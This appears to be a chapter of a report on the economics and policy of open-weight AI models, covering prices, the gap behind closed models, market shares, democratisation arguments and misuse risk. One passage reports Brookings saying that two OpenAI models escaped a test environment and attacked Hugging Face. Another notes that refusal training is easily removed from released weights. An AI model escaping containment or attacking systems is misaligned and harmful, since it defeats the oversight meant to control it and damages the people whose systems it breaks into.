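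## Effects on prices, rivals and market shares

As long as companies keep publishing weights, anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model, which makes it hard for sellers to charge much more than their computing costs. The owner of a closed model competes only with sellers of other models, so it can charge more as long as customers think its model is better. How much more depends on how far behind the open models are and how readily customers switch.

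### Many sellers of one model

Suppose it costs a host $1 to generate a million tokens with an open-weight model, and the host charges $3. Another host with the same weights can charge $2.50 and take most of the customers, since the answers are the same. The first host then has a reason to charge $2, and the price keeps falling until it is just far enough above $1 for a host to stay in business. The company that trained the model has to match that price, so it cannot recover much of the training cost by selling tokens.

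A released model also limits what the owner of a closed model can charge. Suppose the open model costs $4 per million tokens and a typical coding task takes 100,000 tokens, or 40 cents. A closed model fails on five fewer tasks in every hundred, and each failure costs the customer $20 of an engineer's time. The closed model saves $1 per task on average, so the customer should be willing to pay up to $1.40 per task, or $14 per million tokens. If the next open model fails no more often than the closed one, that limit drops to $4.

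Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for these effects on the OpenRouter marketplace. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek's V3, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Five sellers offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million input tokens, weighted by usage, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

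This fits the theory, but the price gap doesn't measure the effect of competition alone, because closed models were somewhat better on average and may also have cost more to run. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounted for about 5% of the variation in log price.

According to Taboga, DeepSeek's open model R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens at its release in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. The price of the best closed models has not kept falling since then. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 in November 2025, but $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The newer model is stronger, so this is not a price rise for the same product, but competition from open models did not stop OpenAI from charging more for its best model.

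Customers who don't need the best model have gained more than those who do. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's finding that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of six to fifty in three years. Better chips and software would have caused much of that drop even without competition between hosts.

### What could keep prices up

A low price per token does not always mean a cheap answer. Taboga compares what several models cost in one standard set of tests in July 2026:

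| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but testing K3 cost only 29% less because it generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model. K3 was the slowest of the five models. The cheapest to test was Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, so open models are not the only source of low prices.

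Hosts also need spare chips before they will undercut one another. If every server is full, a host gains nothing by charging less, and prices rise until some customers stop buying. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, prices could stay well above the cost of computing even for a model with dozens of hosts.

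Fewer companies will probably host models as large as Kimi K3, and Moonshot's licence terms for larger hosts weaken competition further. If a developer stops releasing weights, its next model will face no competition from other hosts.

### How far behind the open models are

The premium that developers can charge for closed models depends on how far those models lead open ones, which researchers usually express in months. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the lead using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If that date is 1 January for the best open model on 1 May, the gap on 1 May is four months. Epoch AI then averages the daily gaps over the period studied.

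The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this definition, the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. It rises to six months if the open model's score must be higher than the closed model's.

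Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap between open and closed models at two to five months. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the figure comes from a composite ranking by AI World and measures how much later the leading open models reached scores similar to those of closed ones.

Raschka uses another index and measures the gap on a single day. He looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

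| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026, average | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hugging Face | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Mozilla estimates the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. These estimates agree fairly well, but they may all understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Unreleased closed models could also make the true gap larger.

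The gap between open-weight and closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a slightly larger average gap than its previous estimate of about three months, from October 2025. In Raschka's data, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at release, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The gap also varies by subject. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5, so a software company could reasonably choose GLM. On Terminal-Bench-Science, however, most of the open models scored below 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, so GLM is probably a poor choice for a scientific laboratory.

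Open models are further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### Why most customers still paid more in 2025

Nagle and Yue found that most customers had not switched to open models, although these appeared to be much cheaper and only a few months behind. They collected daily figures from OpenRouter on prices and token use between May and September 2025, and matched each model with its scores on public tests. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest earners among the open models, brought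 in $76,000.

Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens but earned only about 4% of the revenue, because they cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models. Quality is a less convincing explanation for their small share of use, since open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Nagle and Yue also estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Some versions of the calculation gave a less certain result, and an unmeasured difference such as reliability could account for part of the gap.

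Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons but cannot tell which matter most. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts to suit one model, or may want a large supplier it can hold responsible. Some customers may not know that a cheaper model is just as good. Others misunderstand the risks, such as the people Nagle and Yue met who feared that a Chinese model could pass their questions to foreign agents even if they ran it on their own machines.

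Taboga adds that most customers want a finished service, not just a model. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, also gets software that edits files, runs tests and recovers from errors. A programmer who downloads Kimi K3 gets only the model, and would have to find or build the other software before benefiting from the lower price.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching:

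1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that were both more expensive and worse on a test than some open model. GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 67% on GPQA, while a Qwen model with 235 billion weights cost $0.18 and scored 75%.
2. They recalculated customers' spending as if everyone using those closed models had switched to a better and cheaper open one. The total fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement. The median was 70.6%.
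3. To estimate the size of the whole market, they took a figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Assuming exponential growth, they projected $35.1 billion for the full year.
4. They multiplied $35.1 billion by 70.6%, which gives $24.8 billion.

The market projection is weak because it implies spending of $26.5 billion in the second half of 2025, about three times as much as in the first half. Two other ways of estimating the market gave even larger savings, up to $48.3 billion, but the wide range mainly reflects how little people outside the companies know about total spending.

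Nagle and Yue also had to assume that all customers behave like those on OpenRouter, which handled only about half a percent of their estimated market. They argue that this makes the estimate conservative, because OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try different models. But large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic may get discounts, which would reduce their savings from switching.

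A more basic objection is that a higher test score does not make a model better for every customer. Someone who kept paying for GPT-4.1 may have found that it followed instructions more reliably or made fewer embarrassing mistakes. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model instead.

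The calculation also assumes that prices stay fixed. If most of the market moved to open models within a year, hosts would run short of chips and raise their prices, while the owners of closed models would probably lower theirs. Much of the saving would come out of those owners' revenue, which funds new models, so $24.8 billion is an estimate of what customers could save rather than what the economy would gain.

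For these reasons, the figure is poor evidence of waste and better evidence that customers will pay a great deal for things that prices and test scores do not capture. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models were already saving their users $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, compared with the cheapest closed models of at least equal quality. This estimate excludes the benefits of fine-tuning and any cuts in the price of closed models caused by competition from open ones.

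### How customers respond to price

Other research suggests that price alone does not decide which model people use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. This probably understates the effect of a price cut, because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. The researchers work for OpenRouter or for one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz.

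Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a much stronger short-run response: a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. Even so, a seller that cuts its price by 10% earns about the same revenue and has to pay for the computing needed to process the extra tokens. It has little reason to cut unless it expects to win customers who will stay. This may help explain why Nagle and Yue saw little change in prices within each family of models during the summer of 2025.

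### The reversal on OpenRouter in 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025, and thought it had settled at roughly 30%. It had not. Taboga compares the traffic of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with the total, in trillions of tokens per week:

| Week beginning | All models | The four companies' closed models | Everything else | The four companies' share |
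|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Open models probably handled most of the tokens by July 2026, but the table does not prove it because "Everything else" includes closed models from other companies, such as Alibaba's. It would also include Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot did not release until the following week.

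The four companies' traffic almost tripled in six months, while all other traffic grew nearly sixteen-fold. The four may still have kept most of the revenue. At Nagle and Yue's average prices for 2025, their tokens would have brought in about $24.5 million in that July week, and all the others about $10.3 million. These estimates are rough because prices have since changed.

Lower costs and better open models are likely reasons for the shift. Agents that work on a task for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot, so a lower price per token saves more. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

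OpenRouter makes this kind of move unusually easy, because its customers can change models without signing up with a new supplier. Its figures also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, direct contracts with developers, and models that firms run on their own machines. Both open and closed models have much larger markets elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one host of open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly five times OpenRouter's entire traffic in that July week. It puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion, whereas the four companies' closed models would earn only about $3.4 billion a year on OpenRouter, even at $5 per million tokens.

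The platform is therefore a good place to see which models developers choose when switching is easy. It is a much poorer guide to the whole market, where open models may have a considerably smaller share.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

Open models also compete with one another, and American companies have lost their lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025 and reached a total of 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

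Most of this lead came from Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama's 476 million. Other Chinese models had about 208 million, far fewer than American models. Small models contributed a lot. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with no more than 8 billion weights had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

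Lambert and Brand also counted new derivatives, the fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models that people upload. Derivatives are better evidence of deliberate use than downloads, since somebody usually has to decide to adapt a model. They identified each derivative's parent model from its label, and excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been converted to another format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

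The 69% may be unusually high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share since May 2025 at 40% or more. Even at 40%, Qwen had become the usual starting point for adaptation. Meta's 11% is stronger than it looks, given how few new models it had released in the preceding year.

Qwen is less dominant among the models that customers pay hosts to run. DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, while Qwen's handled 5.6 trillion and Llama's 4.0 trillion. DeepSeek's lead shrank during that year. Its V3 and R1 models together had more than half of all open-model traffic at the start, but by the end no single model had more than a quarter.

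American developers still have some popular open models. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark number of downloads for models of similar size and age. A company with fewer models than Alibaba can apparently still win users quickly with a good release.

### Share prices after R1 and K3

Investors' reactions give another indication of which companies might lose from a strong open model. Taboga compares share prices around the launches of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3:

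| Share or index | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX, semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount after the releases of R1 and K3, but different companies did worst. R1's developer claimed that the model had cost very little to train, and investors apparently concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. K3 was expensive by Chinese standards, so it gave them less reason to expect this. But it threatened Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, faced a similar threat. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but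 have other large businesses, barely moved.

Neither Nvidia's fall of 17.0% nor Zhipu's of 35.1% measures the effect of a release, because that would require knowing how the shares would have moved without it. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Some of this news may have pushed prices up, so the effect of a release could have been larger than the fall.

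The choice of dates also matters. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but Taboga starts measuring on the 24th because commentators dated the reaction to that day. The July falls are even harder to attribute to openness, because Moonshot had promised K3's weights but not yet published them.

In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell almost twice as much as the semiconductor index, which suggests that investors saw a particular threat to Nvidia. In July 2026 they fell less than the index, so there is no sign that K3 hurt Nvidia more than other chip companies. Zhipu's shares fell far too much for general market news to be a likely explanation, though news about Zhipu itself could have contributed.

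Demand for chips grew in the year after R1's release, despite fears that R1 would reduce it. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga attributes the growth partly to cheaper tokens, which encouraged people to use more of them. Demand might have grown as much without R1, since companies were already building data centres and moving to reasoning models that use more tokens per answer.

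## The argument that openness spreads AI capability

Freely available model weights have given researchers more to study, developers more to build with and customers lower prices. Many supporters of open release conclude more broadly that it keeps a few companies from controlling AI. They often say that it "democratises" AI, though "democratise" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of "democratise"

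*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at how AI researchers use the word. Of the papers that claimed to democratise something, 75% did not state the goal and 59% did not explain what would bring it about. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings:

| What spreads | What a release does | How it can spread without a release |
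|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Helps anyone who has suitable hardware or a host | A free chatbot |
| Development of AI | Lets outsiders adapt a model, but not train a new one from scratch | Shared computing, courses, fine-tuning through an API |
| Profits from AI | Little directly | Taxes or donations |
| A say in decisions about AI | Nothing directly | Laws, public hearings, citizens' panels |

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open gave other companies a model they could adapt, but Meta alone chose which version to release, when and on what terms. Releasing a model also doesn't distribute profits. Open models accounted for very little of OpenRouter's revenue in 2025, so their developers had little profit to share. Sharing profits would require something like the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. The suggested threshold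 is at least 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year at present.

A company can also give people a say in its AI without releasing anything. In 2023 Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count this project and Meta's Community Forums as first steps towards democratic control of AI.

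These goals can conflict, because people who have a say may vote to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people need one, and someone could use it to find new poisons. A licensed laboratory could run the tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Seger and colleagues conclude that a say in decisions should take precedence over the other three goals. This is hard to do, because a released model reaches every country and no electorate covers them all. They suggest panels of randomly chosen citizens, but no large developer is known to have let such a panel decide whether to release a model's weights.

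### The argument in four premises

The case for open release is mainly about use and development:

1. Releasing a model's weights lowers the cost of access to it.
2. Many people and firms can act on that access, by using the model, adapting it or building products with it.
3. Their entry limits the power of the leading AI companies.
4. Spreading capable models widely is better than the likely alternative, in which a few companies control them.

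If all four claims are true, governments should generally let companies release weights, and perhaps encourage them to. But someone can agree that releases make AI cheaper and more widely used, and still doubt that they weaken the leading companies or fear the consequences if they do.

### Official support since 2024

American officials made versions of this argument three times in July 2024. On July 10th, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". According to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, they credited these models with driving competition, improving consumer choice and reducing costs, but also warned of risks.

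In 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told an audience of start-up founders that open weights would let them spend their money on products instead of training. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) also warned that a company may start out open to attract developers and then close once they depend on it, that a licence may stop developers from competing, and that criminals may use open models for fraud.

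On the 30th the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the most cautious of the three statements, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The report said that open weights help less wealthy groups take part in AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

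The Trump administration kept the policy but gave a different main reason for it. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for leading American open models and argued that such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards (FedScoop, 2025). That September Gail Slater, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, returned to the competition argument, saying that open models remove "a significant barrier to entry for startups" (Bloomberg Law, *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says*, 2025). In October, *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the FTC had nevertheless taken its 2024 post off its website.

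In July 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it would produce its own open-weight models for science. But the White House's list of 15 critical technologies, published that month, left out open-weight AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

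The two official reasons support different policies. Khan wanted small companies to be able to challenge large ones, but someone mainly concerned about competition with China could be content if a single American company supplied the world with open models.

### Does a free model make AI cheaper?

Kimi K3 is free to download, but few people could afford the hardware to run it, so most would have to buy access from a host.

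Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a better comparison than token prices because they measure the cost of a finished task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs recent open models with slightly older closed ones of similar ability in cybersecurity. On tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These costs are based on developers' list prices and cover only one kind of work, but they support the claim that open models lower the cost of access.

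A harder objection is that open release makes models cheap to use now but may lead to fewer good models later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them freely brings the most benefit in the short run, but companies may invest less in developing new ideas if nobody can profit from them. Bostrom thought that requiring every developer to be open could either speed up progress or slow it down. A voluntary release by one company would more plausibly speed it up, because it leaves other companies' incentives largely intact. Today's releases are voluntary, so this objection counts more against compulsory openness than against releases by Meta or DeepSeek.

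Public money could pay for some of the models that the market does not fund. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise a fixed payment to any American developer whose open model meets set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Officials would have to choose the right standards, and American taxpayers would pay for models that the rest of the world could download for free.

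### Who can act on a release?

Bostrom noted that open-source software tends to help technically skilled users most. A shopkeeper who can't program gains nothing directly from a file of weights, but others can build it into a tool the shopkeeper can use, as developers did for the East African farmers who diagnose cassava plants with their phones. A release can therefore benefit far more people than those who download it.

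Developing new models takes more than access to existing ones. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, handles 46 languages because more than 1,000 volunteers worked on it for a year. Seger and colleagues note that Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government helped fund it. Without that coordination and funding, most of the volunteers could at best have adapted an existing model.

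Use is also concentrated in a few models. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads, according to figures cited by the Open Source Initiative. If the developers of those models chose poor training data or neglected a language, thousands of products may inherit the problem. Fine-tuning can correct some of these problems, as AI Singapore has shown with SEA-LION. Releasing weights has clearly allowed many more people to adapt AI models, though it has given far fewer a part in the basic decisions about how those models are built.

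### Free models and a single owner of chips

Suppose every model in the world were free to download, but one firm owned all the chips that could run them. Anyone could read the weights and write software for them, but they would have to rent time from that firm to get even one answer.

In the earlier example of complements, making the model free cut customers' total price from 66.7 to 50, so use would spread. But the chip owner would earn more than twice as much, and nobody else would earn anything from either good. The owner could also refuse to serve a competitor, or a newspaper that had criticised it.

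If a second firm also had chips and each firm chose how much computing to offer, the price would fall to 33.3. With ten such firms, it would be about 9. The models are free in every case, so the difference in price comes entirely from how many firms own chips. Free models still help customers when one firm owns all the chips, but they do not remove that firm's market power.

In its chapter on competition, NTIA made a similar point about the real market. It judged that open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because developers would still need computing power and other resources. Since then, DeepSeek and Moonshot have come within months of the leading closed models, Moonshot partly by using a design that DeepSeek had published. This suggests that NTIA underestimated what newcomers could do. But Moonshot also needed a great many chips and billions of dollars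 from investors, which few start-ups can get.

Khan and Slater's argument is stronger because it mainly concerns start-ups that build products. A company making software for dentists can switch to an open model if OpenAI doubles its prices. That option limits what OpenAI can charge, but it does not help the company train a rival to OpenAI's next model.

Bostrom expected openness to make computing power matter more, because companies that all know the same methods differ mainly in their chips and data. He thought this would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. He also thought one company was less likely to own most of the world's computing power than to make a decisive discovery in secret. Openness may therefore appeal more to people who fear a secret breakthrough than to people who object to the present distribution of wealth. Hedlin cites an estimate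 that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so influence based on chips would be spread very unevenly between countries.

### Could openness make companies race?

Even if openness limits the leaders' power, the extra competition might be dangerous. Bostrom focused on the last stage before someone builds AI far more capable than people. Suppose making such a system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished. A company with a nine-month lead can do the safety work and still be first. If openness cuts its lead to four months, a rival that skips the work will launch two months before it. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable causes the same problem.

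A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will be reckless. If each company independently had a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance of at least one skipping it would be 27% with three companies and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a company's own staff overlook, and a company that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to rush. He still thought that closer competition would probably increase the long-term risk to humanity, though he called his conclusions tentative. He favoured openness about safety methods and companies' goals, which spreads useful knowledge without necessarily helping anyone build a stronger system.

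Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing research and code, and his article appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. A rival learns little from weights alone about how to train a better model, so his worry applies more to a detailed technical report from DeepSeek than to Meta's release of an older model. Weights can still help indirectly. For example, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data.

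The leading closed laboratories would race one another even if nobody released models openly, but open models limit how long they could all pause without being overtaken. The best open model was 93 days behind in early December 2026, so if every closed laboratory stopped for six months, an open model might pass them halfway through. Catching up might take longer if open developers depend on copying the leaders, because they would have nothing new to copy.

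Bostrom considered a compromise in which companies are open now and close when their systems become dangerous. But if they can close at any time, the public can't count on openness to prevent a monopoly later. Khan also discussed companies that start open and then close, though her warning was about commercial motives.

### Misuse and copies that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to spreading capable models is that some people will use them to do harm. A developer that releases weights can no longer monitor or block these people, as AISI points out. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

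A mistaken release also cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the relevant capability. Developers therefore have a reason to test a model thoroughly and wait before releasing it, even when the release looks safe.

Some lawmakers have tried to make developers responsible for what happens after they release a model. Nobel and colleagues argue that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not meet, because they can't update or control other people's copies. TechFreedom (2024) preferred using the FTC's existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices. Those powers work well against an identifiable company, but much less well against an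 anonymous person running a downloaded model at home.

### Harmful compared with what?

Supporters of open release reply that critics should count only the harm a model adds. NTIA calls this the marginal risk, meaning the risk from releasing a model's weights compared with the risk from existing technology, including closed models. Fraudsters can already download dozens of models that can write convincing emails, so another of the same quality adds little risk. The marginal risk could be large for the first downloadable model that gives real help with a new kind of attack.

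This reply therefore works best for developers that trail the frontier. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (CAISI, 2026). That lowers K3's marginal risk but does not eliminate it, because the stronger closed models come with monitoring that K3 lacks. Marginal risk should be measured against other downloadable models and against closed models as criminals can actually use them.

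Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release at a time. If each new model raises the total risk by 5%, every release looks harmless compared with the previous one, but ten releases raise the risk by 63%. To avoid this, a government could also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date.

The delay before open models catch up gives people time to prepare. AISI found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months in hacking, but the gap had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026. If a hospital takes eight months to replace vulnerable software, the shorter gap could leave it exposed for at least a month.

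Hedlin uses the same comparison to argue that banning American companies from releasing weights would remove little risk, because criminals could still download Chinese models. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but a much weaker one against a joint agreement with China. Hedlin hopes the two countries will eventually reach such an agreement on safety standards for open models.

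### Models that defenders control

Supporters also reply that defenders need capable models that nobody else can restrict. Their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which staff investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model, after closed models had blocked the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack code left their machines. Brookings adds that the attackers were two closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment.

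Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. The owners of those models could give approved security teams a less restricted version, and AISI's idea of preparation time assumes that defenders can get access to the strongest closed models first. But a team under attack can't wait for approval, so Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model tested and ready beforehand.

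Attackers can download the same model, so whether release helps defenders more than attackers depends on how hard a particular threat is to defend against. When a defender finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maker can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Bostrom describes the opposite case, a harmful microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to protect against. There, each additional person with access adds to the danger, and giving defenders the same model does little to reduce it. A company could therefore reasonably release a model that is good at finding software flaws but withhold an otherwise equally capable one that would help people make biological weapons.

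## The argument that openness concentrates AI capability

A released model gives everyone the same files, but a company with hundreds of thousands of chips and a billion customers can earn far more from them than a student can. Some economists and social scientists therefore argue that open release leaves the largest technology companies as powerful as before, or makes them more powerful. There is good evidence that openness doesn't remove these companies' advantages, but much less evidence that it adds to them.

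### How a free model could help the largest companies

The argument has five steps:

1. A company can earn money from a model only if it also has complementary assets, such as chips, customers and data.
2. A few large companies hold most of these assets.
3. Free models make the assets more valuable, because customers need them to use the models.
4. Outside developers improve a released model, and its owner can use their work in its own products.
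5. Open release therefore strengthens the companies that hold the assets.

The economist David Teece developed the idea of complementary assets in 1986 to explain why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the companies that imitate them. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply it to AI and offer insulin as a comparison. Patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. For AI, they name six assets:

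- computing power for training;
- computing power and software for running the model for customers;
- safety procedures;
- benchmarks;
- training data that is not public;
- feedback from users, which helps a company improve its model and so attract more users.

They expect a few companies to control the main models while newcomers build applications on top, as app developers do on Apple's and Google's phones.

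David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West made a related argument in *Nature* in 2024. As *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) summarises it, even the most open models do not let people take a meaningful part in AI while a few firms control the computing power used to train and run them.

In *The great Transformer* (2021), Luitse and Denkena apply similar reasoning to the transformer itself, arguing that Google's design started a race for ever bigger models and shifted power towards large technology companies. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI sold through an API and licensed exclusively to Microsoft. The transformer made large numbers of chips more useful, so publishing the design helped whoever had enough computing power. OpenAI gained more from it at first than Google did.

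The claim that free models raise the value of other assets follows from the economics of complements, and free software provides some precedents. Taboga notes that Amazon's cloud division built a business around free software it did not own, and that Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud. Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that a company could build outside developers' improvements into its own products at little cost. There was plenty of such outside work after LLaMA leaked. By their count, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced by the end of 2023 were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants.

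Azoulay and colleagues, however, accept only part of this argument. They think the best hope for competition may be a "rogue" technology giant that releases its models openly to weaken other giants. Android, Google's open phone operating system, helped hold down iPhone prices in this way. But few companies developed new phone operating systems after Android appeared, and a giant's free model could similarly discourage others from training their own. Such a release might therefore help start-ups that build applications but harm those that want to compete with the giant's next model.

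### Chips

Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Azoulay and his co-authors point out that publishing Llama's weights gave nobody else control over those chips, so Meta alone would decide how to train the next version.

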